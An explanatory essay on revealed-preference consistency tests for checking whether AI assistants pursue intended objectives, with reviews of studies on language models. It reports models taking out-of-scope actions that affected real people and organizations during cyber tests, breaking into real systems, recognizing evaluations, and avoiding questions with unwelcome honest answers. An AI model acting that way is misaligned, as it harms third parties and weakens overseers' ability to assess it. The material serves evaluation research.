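All these calculations concern agents that choose erratically. But an assistant that wants only vegetables, and buys as many as it can afford, will satisfy GARP on every set of budgets, because its choices do maximize an objective. Increasing the number of pairs from one to 25 raises a consistency test's power against random choice from 11% to 95%, but its power against this assistant remains zero.

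Predictive success doesn't help catch the wrong objective either. On the 25 pairs, the assistant that wants only vegetables scores about 0.95, the highest possible score, and so does an assistant that maximizes exactly what the household wants. If training makes AI systems more consistent, their scores on such tests will rise whether or not their objectives are right.

A test has no power against a coherent agent with the wrong objective unless it uses the intended objective. To distinguish the intended objective from a particular rival, the test also needs a menu where the two rank different options highest. If the agent maximizes one of them without error, a single choice from such a menu shows which one.

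### Choosing menus on which the objectives disagree

The first household's intended objective is *v*³*m*, and a plausible rival is *vm*, which is maximized by splitting the money equally. To separate them, the evaluator needs two bundles that they rank in opposite orders. One way to find such a pair is to fix one bundle, say (50,50), add ten portions of vegetables, and calculate how many ready meals would make the new bundle, (60,*m*), exactly as good as the old one. The answer is about 28.9 under *v*³*m* and about 41.7 under *vm*. For any *m* between those numbers, (60,*m*) scores higher on the intended objective and (50,50) scores higher on the rival. A choice between (60,35) and (50,50) therefore separates the two objectives. A choice between (60,45) and (50,50) does not, because (60,45) scores higher on both.

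One menu can test for several rival objectives at once if it includes the bundle each one ranks highest. On a menu of (75,25), (50,50) and (100,0), the intended objective ranks the first bundle highest, *vm* the second, and an objective that values only vegetables the third.

Some rivals are hard to catch because they barely differ from the intended objective. An assistant that should spend half its money on vegetables but spends 51% wastes only about 0.02% of the second household's budget, so the evaluator loses little by missing it. Evaluators should focus on rivals that agree with the intended objective almost everywhere but differ greatly in a few places. One example is the earlier objective that ranked any order with 101 or more ready meals above all smaller orders, which one week with ready meals at 50 cents would have exposed.

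Randomly drawn weeks are an inefficient way to find such a disagreement. If two objectives lead to different orders in 1% of ordinary weeks, a hundred random weeks have only a 63% chance of including at least one such week. Training can make the problem worse because developers tend to correct the mistakes they see, so a wrong objective is more likely to remain if it leads to the same choices as the intended one on the menus developers normally use.

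This approach is limited because the evaluator has to think of the rival objective first. A menu designed to separate *v*³*m* from *vm* may be unable to detect an objective that also depends on which shop pays the developer a commission. To test for that, the evaluator would have to vary the commission separately from prices and quality. Unusual menus may also be easier for the AI to recognize as tests.

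### Rare departures

An assistant may choose as intended almost every time and depart from the objective only occasionally, for reasons the evaluator can't guess. Random sampling is useful here, because it doesn't require a list of rivals. Suppose the assistant fails with the same probability *p* on each use, independently of the other uses. It then has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

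*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people then use the assistant a million times, the evidence is compatible with about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to about one failure per million uses would take three million clean trials. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, then 3,000 trials have only a 3% chance of revealing the problem, although a million uses would produce about ten failures.

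A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Developers might respond by changing the assistant and testing again, but repeated attempts weaken the evidence, even with fresh trials each time. A version that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If developers test 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

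The bound also holds only if the trials are independent draws from the same mix of situations that the assistant will face in use. Suppose the 3,000 trials include no weeks in which a manufacturer recalls a product. If recalls affect 1% of real weeks and the assistant mishandles half of those, it will fail 5,000 times in a million weeks, five times the supposed upper bound. Dependence between trials is harder to notice. An evaluator who runs 30 prompts 100 times each has 3,000 results, but if failure depends entirely on the prompt, they provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

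Evaluators who know which situations are risky can test them more heavily. In the recall example, 300 clean trials in recall weeks would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in those weeks. Recall weeks make up 1% of all weeks, so they could then account for at most about 100 failures per million weeks. Random sampling from all weeks would need about 30,000 clean trials to give the same assurance.

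A recent incident shows how much a test's results can depend on the situation chosen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic adds to its general release models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Those runs don't measure the failure rate in ordinary office work, which is presumably far lower. Forty-three clean runs of office work would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7% in that work, and would not have limited the rate in cyber tests.

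The calculations so far assume that the evaluator recognizes every failure. If reviewers notice only 60% of failures, then 3,000 trials with no reported failure give a bound of about 0.17% instead of 0.1%. Missed failures can become the main problem when the evaluator has to search many transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

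Dividing 3 by 481 million would not give a valid estimate for future use, because the transcripts were not randomly drawn from that use and many came from tasks in which a break-in was never possible. The search found all four known incidents, but this is only weak evidence that it works. A search that catches each incident with 47% probability would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so other kinds of incident may have been harder to find.

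### The dispute over Anthropic's risk reports

An assessment of a whole AI model combines many tests, and nobody can calculate its power with a formula. How much we learn from a pass still depends on how likely the assessment was to catch a dangerous model. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes. If the assessment catches dangerous models 95% of the time, a pass reduces that chance to about 0.6%. If it catches them 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to about 8%.

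Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment in a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It cites the company's experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and an assessment of their alignment. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

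In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged its argument and did not rerun the tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

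Anthropic's report acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than it expects. Either problem would make the assessment less likely to catch a wrong objective.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier assessment, of the model Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. The reviewers knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be others like them. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said they would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

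Known misses of this kind can help estimate an assessment's power. Suppose an assessment finds 20 problems, and users independently find 10, 6 of which the assessment also found. We might then estimate that the assessment catches about 60% of all problems, which implies about 33 in total, with about 9 still undiscovered. This assumes that all problems are about equally easy to find and that users don't tend to find the same ones as the assessment. The 60% estimate is probably too high for misalignment that appears only in rare situations, since both the assessment and the users would tend to miss it.

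Evaluators can also train models with known faults and count how many the assessment catches. If it catches ten out of ten, the 95% lower bound on its power is about 74%, but this bound applies only to faults like the ones the evaluators thought to build. Evaluators can avoid this difficulty by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe, whatever its objective. But this argument needs tests that would detect dangerous capabilities, and it will stop working once models have those capabilities.

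## Random choices and small violations

A language model writes its answers by repeatedly drawing the next word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution. A household that sends the same request twice may therefore get two different orders. An exact consistency test treats a randomly drawn choice like any other, so a rare slip can make a long record fail.

Suppose an assistant has 10 to spend on two goods in each order. It usually splits the money equally, but on 1% of orders it spends more than two thirds on the more expensive good. If some orders are at prices (1,2) and others at (2,1), one such slip at each set of prices is enough to violate GARP. The chance of a violation is about 1% with ten orders at each set of prices, 40% with a hundred, and 99% with five hundred.

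Tiny variations in choices can violate GARP if the budgets are similar enough. Suppose the share spent on vegetables is equally likely to fall anywhere between 49% and 51%, and the prices are (1,1.02) and (1.02,1). Ten orders at each set of prices then have an 89% chance of violating GARP, although no contradiction involves a saving of more than 0.02% of the budget. An evaluator could remove most of the randomness by making the model always write its most probable next word, but would then be testing a version the household doesn't use.

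People fail exact tests too. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) examines an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about dividing money between three states of the world. Only 13% satisfied GARP. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum) reports that 396 of 494 households in a set of supermarket records violated it at least once. Results like these have led economists to measure how badly choices fail the tests and to ask whether ordinary mistakes could explain the failures.

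### Three measures of inconsistency

The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat proposed in 1973, measures how much we must shrink the budgets to remove every contradiction. We choose a number *e* between 0 and 1 and count *q*ₜ as directly revealed preferred to *q*ₛ only if *p*ₜ·*q*ₛ ≤ *e* *p*ₜ·*q*ₜ. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of *e* at which the choices satisfy GARP.

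The orders (2,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,2) at prices (2,1) contradict each other. Each cost 10 and would have cost 8 in the other week. If *e* is 0.9, we compare 8 with 9, and the contradiction remains. When *e* falls to 0.8, we compare 8 with 8, so neither preference is strict, GARP holds, and the CCEI is 0.8.

The money pump index of Echenique and colleagues measures how much a hypothetical trader could earn from the contradiction, as a share of the assistant's spending. The trader buys (4,2) for 8 at the first week's prices and (2,4) for 8 at the second week's, then sells each bundle to the assistant for 10 in the week the assistant chooses it. The trader earns 4 and the assistant spends 20, so the index is 0.2. For a longer cycle, we add up the savings at every step and divide by the assistant's total spending. The index doesn't assume that anyone will exploit the assistant.

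Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to find the largest subset of the data that is consistent with maximization, as Apesteguia and Ballester recount in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015). Either of the two orders is consistent with maximization alone, but both together are not, so the largest consistent subset contains only one of the two choices.

The measures can disagree because the CCEI depends on the smallest saving in a cycle, the money pump index on all the savings, and the Houtman–Maks index only on the number of choices that must be removed. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example that we can adapt to groceries. Two assistants have 60 to spend each week, and prices alternate between (2,6) and (3,3). One assistant spends 10% on vegetables in nine weeks and 90% in the tenth. The other switches between 10% and 90% every week.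 Both records contain the same contradiction, between buying (3,9) at prices (2,6) and buying (18,2) at prices (3,3), where the possible savings are 20% and 40% respectively.

| Orders | CCEI | Money pump index of each conflicting pair | Largest consistent subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,4) and (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,1) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 of 2 |
| (4.9,5) and (5,4.9) at prices (1,1.02) and (1.02,1) | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1 of 2 |
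| 10% on vegetables in nine weeks, 90% in one | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9 of 10 |
| 10% and 90% in alternate weeks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 of 10 |

The last two rows matter most for a system that samples its answers. The CCEI can't show whether an assistant departs from its usual objective once or half the time. The Houtman–Maks index can, but it gives the negligible contradiction in the second row the same score as the serious one in the first.

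Exact ties cause a further problem. Suppose the assistant has 9 to spend each week, and buys (1,4) at prices (1,2) in the first week and (3,3) at prices (2,1) in the second. The second order would have cost exactly 9 in the first week, and the first order only 6 in the second week, so the choices violate GARP. But any reduction in the budgets, however small, breaks the tie, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is 3/18, or about 0.17. If the assistant had bought (2.99,3.02) instead of (3,3), there would have been no violation and the index would have been zero. Andrews considers such jumps unappealing in a measure meant for training AI systems. He proves that a CCEI of 1 almost certainly means that GARP holds if the evaluator draws prices at random from a continuous range and each choice uses the whole budget and depends only on its own prices and budget.

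The money pump index can also be hard to calculate for a long record, because each cycle has its own value. Echenique and colleagues count about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles in 26 observations. They suggest reporting the mean or median, but Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues show in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* that computing either is impractical for large data sets.

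### What a score of 0.8 means

Echenique objects to the way researchers often describe a CCEI of 0.8, as wasting 20% of the budget, because waste presupposes a goal that the consumer could have reached more cheaply, and no utility function fits the choices exactly. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a more careful interpretation. For some well-behaved utility function, no order had an equally good alternative that was more than about 20% cheaper. For every such function, at least one order had an equally good alternative that was nearly 20% cheaper. The CCEI therefore describes the worst order under the most favourable utility function. For the pair (2,4) and (4,2), the average waste under such a favourable function can be as low as 10%, as the earlier division between inconsistency and misfit showed.

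No theory determines how high the score should be. Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons". *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reports cutoffs of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 in the literature.

The same cutoff can be strict on one set of budgets and meaningless on another. At prices (1,1.1) and (1.1,1), even the most contradictory pair of orders has a CCEI of about 0.91, so every assistant clears a cutoff of 0.90. At prices (1,2) and (2,1), an assistant that picks a random point on each budget line scores at least 0.95 on 91% of pairs and 0.8 or lower on only 4%. The pair (2,4) and (4,2) scores 0.8, which is unusually inconsistent even for random choice, but we can't tell this from the score without the comparison.

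Cherchye and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the agent chooses the proportions of goods at random, without regard to prices. The evaluator shuffles the observed proportions among the budgets many times, rescales each purchase to use the whole budget, and calculates the CCEI of each shuffled record. If the real record has a higher CCEI than at least 95% of the shuffled records, the evaluator rejects random choice.

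An assistant that splits its money equally between two goods orders (5,2.5) at prices (1,2) and (2.5,5) at prices (2,1). Swapping the ratio of the two goods between these orders gives (2,4) and (4,2), which lowers the CCEI from 1 to 0.8. Two orders have only two possible arrangements, too few to reject anything at the 5% level, but five orders have 120.

This test requires evidence before accepting that the agent maximizes something. It can miss maximizers whose choices are very regular, such as an assistant that always buys two portions of vegetables for each ready meal, because shuffling leaves their orders unchanged.

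### Maximization with errors

Other tests assume instead that the agent maximizes an objective, but that errors make the recorded choices or prices differ from the true ones. They check whether errors of a plausible kind could have produced the observed violations.

If we put no restrictions on the errors, we can explain any set of choices as maximization with mistakes. For example, we could say that the assistant who ordered (2,4) and (4,2) meant to buy (6,2) and (2,6) and made a mistake both times. Earlier tests assumed that errors followed a normal distribution with a known spread. Echenique and colleagues applied one of these tests to their supermarket data, where the typical money pump index was about 6% of food spending. They found that errors in the recorded prices could account for the violations.

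Aguiar and Kashaev make a weaker assumption. In their experimental application, errors can be large and can depend on the prices and the person, but they must average zero across the population for each choice. The test searches for errors, together with the numbers from Afriat's theorem, that make everyone's true choices consistent and bring these averages as close to zero as possible. If the closest averages are still too far from zero to be due to chance, the test rejects maximization.

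They applied this to the experiment in which 13% of people satisfied GARP. One version assumed that people's hands trembled, so they selected a different point on the screen from the one they wanted. It gave a test statistic of 299, well above the critical value of 180, so trembling alone could not explain the violations. The other version assumed that people misread the prices. Its statistic was only 18, so the test did not reject maximization.

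The same distinction is useful for an AI. An assistant may choose the right order but write it down wrongly, or it may misread the prices and choose the order that would be best if its reading were correct. The two errors have different remedies. Both cost the household money, so they can be harmful even when a test fails to reject the hypothesis that the assistant maximizes with errors.

Errors that average zero can also hide GARP violations. Suppose every run of an assistant orders (2,4) in the first week and (4,2) in the second. Half the runs might have intended (3.5,3.25) and then (4.75,0.5), while the other half intended (0.5,4.75) and then (3.25,3.5). Each pair of intentions satisfies GARP, and the errors cancel across the runs. The zero-average restriction is harder to satisfy when budgets are more varied, which is presumably why the trembling-hand version could fail on 50 choices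 per person.

Aguiar and Kashaev also tested whether Spanish households plan their spending consistently over time, discounting each future period by a constant factor. An exact test rejected this model for 84% of people living alone and 90% of couples, which suggests little difference between the groups. After allowing for errors in reported consumption, they could no longer reject it for people living alone but still strongly rejected it for couples. Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that combining two people's preferences can make a household's choices inconsistent over time even if each person is consistent. But the sample had 2,004 couples and only 185 people living alone, so the test was probably also better at detecting violations among couples.

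### Different objectives in different runs

An AI may be more like the couples than like one person who sometimes chooses by mistake. It might act on one objective in some runs and on another in others. Random utility models describe this possibility by assuming that the agent draws an objective from a fixed probability distribution and then maximizes it without error. The evaluator observes only how often the agent makes each choice.

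*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) presents a test of whether any distribution over objectives could have produced the observed frequencies. Kitamura and Stoye developed it for populations of consumers, each with their own objective, but an evaluator can use a model's runs in place of the consumers.

On the two grocery budgets, a contradiction requires an order from the dangerous third of each budget line. No single objective can lead to both orders, so if every run maximizes some objective, the frequencies of dangerous orders on the two budgets can't add up to more than 100%. No distribution over objectives fits if 70% of runs place a dangerous order at prices (1,2) and 40% do so at prices (2,1), but one does fit if the frequencies are 30% and 40%.

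With more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye cut each budget into pieces wherever another budget crosses it. All choices within a piece reveal the same preferences, so only the frequency of each piece matters. A computer then lists every combination of pieces, one from each budget, that a single objective could produce. The observed frequencies fit a random utility model if and only if they are a weighted average of these combinations. If they are not, the test measures how far they are from the nearest weighted average and uses resampled data to judge whether chance could explain the gap. In an application to British household spending, the longest list had 336,467 combinations. The frequencies did not fit exactly, but the discrepancy was not statistically significant.

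Suppose an assistant draws a new objective at random for each order, with an equal chance of wanting only vegetables or only ready meals. A quarter of its pairs of orders violate GARP, yet a random utility model fits its choice frequencies exactly. The model describes the assistant accurately, but the assistant doesn't serve a household that wants both goods. Every order contains only one of them, so it is worth nothing by the household's objective, √(*vm*).

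The evaluator can learn more by requesting both orders in the same run. If the assistant keeps one objective throughout a run, none of these pairs will violate GARP, whereas a quarter will if it draws a new objective for each order. However, an assistant that can see its first order may match it to appear consistent, so this comparison can overstate how stable the objective is.

An evaluator can also look for one dominant objective. Crawford and De Rock describe work by Dean and Martin that searches for the largest group of consumers whose choices a single utility function can explain. For an AI, the equivalent is the largest share of runs that fit one objective. A share of 95% would suggest occasional departures from that objective, while 50% would suggest at least two objectives. The evaluator needs to compare either figure with the result for random choices, since almost all runs could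 fit one objective if the test used only a few easy budgets.

Random utility models require the distribution over objectives to be the same for every menu. If higher vegetable prices made the assistant more likely to adopt a frugal persona, its choice frequencies might not fit any such model, even though each order was best by the objective it had at the time. Many distributions can also produce the same frequencies, so a good fit doesn't show which objectives the AI is using.

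A good fit doesn't even show that the AI has objectives. One assistant might pick a random point on every budget line. Another might draw a number *a* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then maximize *v*ᵃ*m*¹⁻ᵃ. The second assistant spends a share *a* of the money on vegetables, so its orders have the same frequencies as the first assistant's. No number of separately sampled orders at ordinary prices could distinguish the two.

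### The Luce rule

Evaluators who want a single set of utilities often use a narrower model, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option *x* has a positive weight *w*(*x*), and the agent chooses it from a menu with probability

*w*(*x*) / (sum of the weights of all options on the menu).

If soup has a weight of 6, salad 3 and curry 1, the assistant chooses soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and curry 10%. Without curry, it chooses soup 67% of the time and salad 33%. Soup is twice as likely as salad on both menus. Under the Luce rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), characterizes the rule.

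Under the Luce rule, the logarithm of an option's weight serves as its utility. The rule is a special case of random utility, in which the agent adds independent random noise of a particular shape to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. Differences between fitted utilities measure strength of preference relative to noise. Choosing soup twice as often as salad could reflect a slight preference with little noise or a strong preference with a lot of noise.

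Language models use the same formula to choose words. The network gives each possible next word a score, and the word's weight is the exponential of that score. The model's choices between dishes can still violate IIA, because the scores depend on the whole prompt, including the other dishes on the menu.

Similar options are a common reason IIA fails. Suppose an assistant chooses soup over salad in 200 of 300 runs, and the evaluator then adds a second brand of soup. If the assistant first decides between soup and salad, and then picks a brand at random, it will choose each of the three options about 100 times. The ratio of the original soup to salad falls from 2:1 to 1:1. The Luce rule can't explain this change, but a random utility model can if both soups have higher utility than salad in two thirds of the draws.

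A program that fits the Luce rule to these 600 choices by maximum likelihood, the standard method, will still return weights of 1.5 for the original soup, 1.25 for the new brand and 1 for salad. These weights predict 180 choices of soup on the first menu, instead of the observed 200, and 80 choices of salad on the second, instead of the observed 100. A chi-squared test, which compares predicted and observed counts, gives a statistic of 13.9. This is above the 5% threshold of 3.8, so the Luce rule does not fit.

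The program returns weights because it finds the ones that match the data best, however poor the best match is. This can produce a plausible ranking for an agent that has no ranking. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons of each pair, an assistant chooses soup over salad 90 times, salad over curry 80 times and curry over soup 70 times. Its preferences run in a circle. The best-fitting weights are 1.5 for soup and 1 each for salad and curry, so soup looks like the favourite. These weights predict that the assistant will choose soup over curry 60% of the time, but it did so 30% of the time.

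No distribution over rankings can explain these choices either. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority choices, so their frequencies can't add up to more than 200%, but here they add up to 240%. Reporting only the fitted utilities would hide these failures. An evaluator could expose them by reporting the predicted and observed frequencies for each pair, or by checking the predictions on menus left out of the fitting.

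A perfect fit to the Luce rule can have more than one explanation. An assistant that ignores the menu and picks every dish with equal probability obeys the rule exactly, with equal weights, and so does one that understands the dishes and is indifferent between them.

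## Consistency tests run on language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first of these tests, run on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each problem, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. Each set of 25 problems produced one score, and the researchers collected 100 scores in each of four domains: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for oneself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes.

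The model's choices satisfied GARP in 95, 89, 81 and 92 of the 100 sets. The test was demanding, since 99.9% of simulated random shoppers violated GARP on the same budgets. The researchers also recruited 347 Americans and tried two variations on the problems. One changed the price format from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves the budget unchanged. The other replaced the budget with a list of 11 options taken from it.

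| Average CCEI | People, original format | GPT-3.5, original format | GPT-3.5, new price format | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores also fell in some domains, but by less. In the original format, GPT-3.5 almost always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. In the new format, this response nearly disappeared for risk and time and reversed slightly for sharing. Chen and colleagues suspect that when the price format was unfamiliar, the model fell back on patterns common in its training text, such as splitting equally. The experiment therefore supports the consistency claim for the original price format but counts against it for the new one.

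The study also shows that passing a consistency test is little evidence that a model maximizes its intended values. The researchers fitted a utility formula to the sharing choices of people and of GPT-3.5. At equal prices, the fitted formulas imply that people keep about 82 of the 100 points and the model keeps about 52. The model was more consistent than the people. But if it chose on behalf of someone with the typical person's preferences, it would give away about 30 points too many.

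### Moral questions with prices

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extended the method to moral opinions. Models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. Each of 39 models completed 160 rounds, and in each round it had to pick one of 100 combinations of ratings that all satisfied an artificial budget. In one round, for example, the first rating counted double and the total had to be 12, so a model that raised the first rating by one point had to lower the others by two points in total. Other rounds applied the budget to disagreement instead.

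Seror compared each model's CCEI with the scores of 1,000 simulated models that chose at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the simulated ones. About two would do so by chance, so some of the seven probably do have fairly stable rankings. But 30 models did not beat even 90% of the simulated ones. Some of those 30 were clearly not weighing the options. Several picked "Option 1" in every round, and one sometimes added a note that its selection was random.

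Even among the seven, the CCEI was as low as 0.33. Seror treats these scores as lower bounds, because each list was a random sample of the affordable combinations and might have omitted the one a consistent model would have picked. One of the seven, Llama 3.2 1B, rated all five statements 0 when it answered without constraints, but its choices under the budgets best fit ideal ratings between 2.2 and 2.8. So even when there is some evidence that a model chooses consistently, the preferences behind its choices may differ from the ones it states.

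### Utilities fitted to pairs of statements

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, makes the best-known claim that language models have coherent values. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted utilities to the answers. They concluded that larger models have more coherent preferences. They also found that some of the resulting objectives were unappealing, which is relevant to whether the models maximize their intended values.

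A fitting program returns utilities even when the choices are cyclic, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a prediction that could fail. If a model prefers *A* to *B*, and prefers an improved version *A*⁺ to *A*, it should also prefer *A*⁺ to *B*. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote six variations of each, giving seven versions ordered from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given set of seven versions and comparison statement if the share of trials in which it chooses the version over the comparison statement never falls as the versions become more desirable.

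Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 model configurations. For 15 of them, they report comparisons between versions from the same ladder, and these models chose the better version 97% of the time. But on average, the 16 configurations passed only 59.5% of the comparisons with other statements. The lowest score was 10%, for a model without any training as an assistant, and the highest was 80%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Size didn't reliably help. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25%, 54% and 41% of the time without reasoning, and 58%, 74% and 59% with it. (Reasoning was not always an improvement, since it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 from about 80% to 71%.)

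This is a strict test, because one lost choice out of 20 can make a ladder fail. About 77% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant trend in order of desirability, so most choices did respond to the improvements. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model passes if it makes the same choice at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but with reasoning on, it also had the smallest share of significant trends, at 58%. Part of its success may therefore come from comparisons in which the improvements made no difference. Making the same choice throughout can be reasonable, for example if the other statement is about saving many lives.

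Failure rates varied by topic. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom, and they did almost as badly on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce contradictions in their training text on subjects where people disagree. If so, high consistency on uncontroversial questions is weak evidence of consistency on the questions where an evaluator most needs to know a model's priorities.

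### Choosing a task and then starting it

Wang and colleagues replaced hypothetical questions with choices that had a consequence. Each of 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to begin the one it chose. In one experiment, the models made 900 choices between questions, most of them from Quora, and answered the ones they picked. In another, they made 720 choices between professional tasks. The researchers cut off work on the professional tasks after 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but did not tell the models this before they chose. A third experiment offered a short and a long version of the same task.

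The models had many preferences in common. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and scientific and technical work to real estate. For the same amount of writing, they tended to choose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. Nearly all of them had the same favorite group of questions, which the researchers had written to match the essays that models produce when they can choose any topic.

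Wang and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often three choices formed a cycle. A model that picks at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time on average. More capable models produced cycles less often. For the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67.

Part of this trend may come from the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker models, favoured the first-listed professional task by odds of 257 to 1. Because the researchers randomized the order, a model that always takes the first option produces as many cycles as one that flips a coin. Without the models that had the strongest position bias, the correlation for Quora questions was still −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models.

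Wang and colleagues argue that a cycle in a model's choices is incoherent whether position bias or a real conflict of preferences causes it. The user does get incoherent choices either way, but the remedies differ. Asking each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, can reduce position bias but would not fix circular preferences.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of its returns, and made the models answer with a single letter. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results before testing for cycles. On these averages, 11 of the 12 models had transitive preferences in at least 95% of the cases tested, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, in 86%. No model preferred a portfolio with a lower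 return and more risk.

The strength of these preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the first two shifted the odds between those two, which violates the Luce rule. The shift rarely reversed a clear preference, but it could change the choice when a model was close to indifferent.

The models also differed in how they weighed risk against return, although nearly all of them passed the same tests. The formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted to Qwen 3 (8B) ranks a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% above one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%. The formula they fitted to Ministral 3 ranks the two the other way round. Both models avoid cycles almost perfectly, but these rankings can't both be right for the same investor.

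### The aversion to unwelcome truths

One finding of Wang and colleagues bears more directly on the alignment claim, because developers generally want assistants to be honest. The researchers had models rate each Quora question by how unwelcome an honest answer would be to the person asking. All 20 models avoided questions with a high rating. The pooled estimate implies that a model picks the more comfortable of two questions about 86% of the time if they differ only in this respect. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, meaning that the model avoids situations in which it would have to disappoint people, even though it doesn't flatter them.

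There are two reasons for caution. The models often disagreed about the labels, so some other feature of the questions could be responsible. Also, an intended objective that requires honest answers may not specify which of two people to help when only one can get an answer. An assistant could avoid awkward questions when it has an alternative and still answer them honestly when it has none. The preference would do more harm in an agent that decides for itself which messages to handle first or which problems to include in a report.

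### Letting a model decline to choose

All these studies forced models to pick an option. *Mind the Gap* examines what happens when they don't have to. The study covered 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The researchers ranked each model's values twice, first by asking which of two values matters more and then by having it choose what to do in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. (By the stricter standard of Wang and colleagues, both rankings are stated preferences, because nobody carried out the decisions.)

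Agreement between the two rankings varied widely when both parts forced a choice. The researchers then allowed models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the first part, and dropped those answers from the ranking. Agreement rose in most models, and for Llama 3.1 405B the rank correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models when the researchers allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too.

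The rise makes sense if forced answers to abstract questions are partly noise. The fall is harder to interpret because models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions, and some did so in nearly all the dilemmas. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, but a single ranking of all 16 values requires at least 15. A correlation near zero may then mean that too few comparisons remained, not that the model acts against its values.

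"Depends" can also be the best answer. A household may care more about vegetables than convenience in most weeks, but less when someone is ill. An evaluator who forces a choice or discards "depends" answers loses this information. It is better to ask what the answer depends on and then vary that feature.

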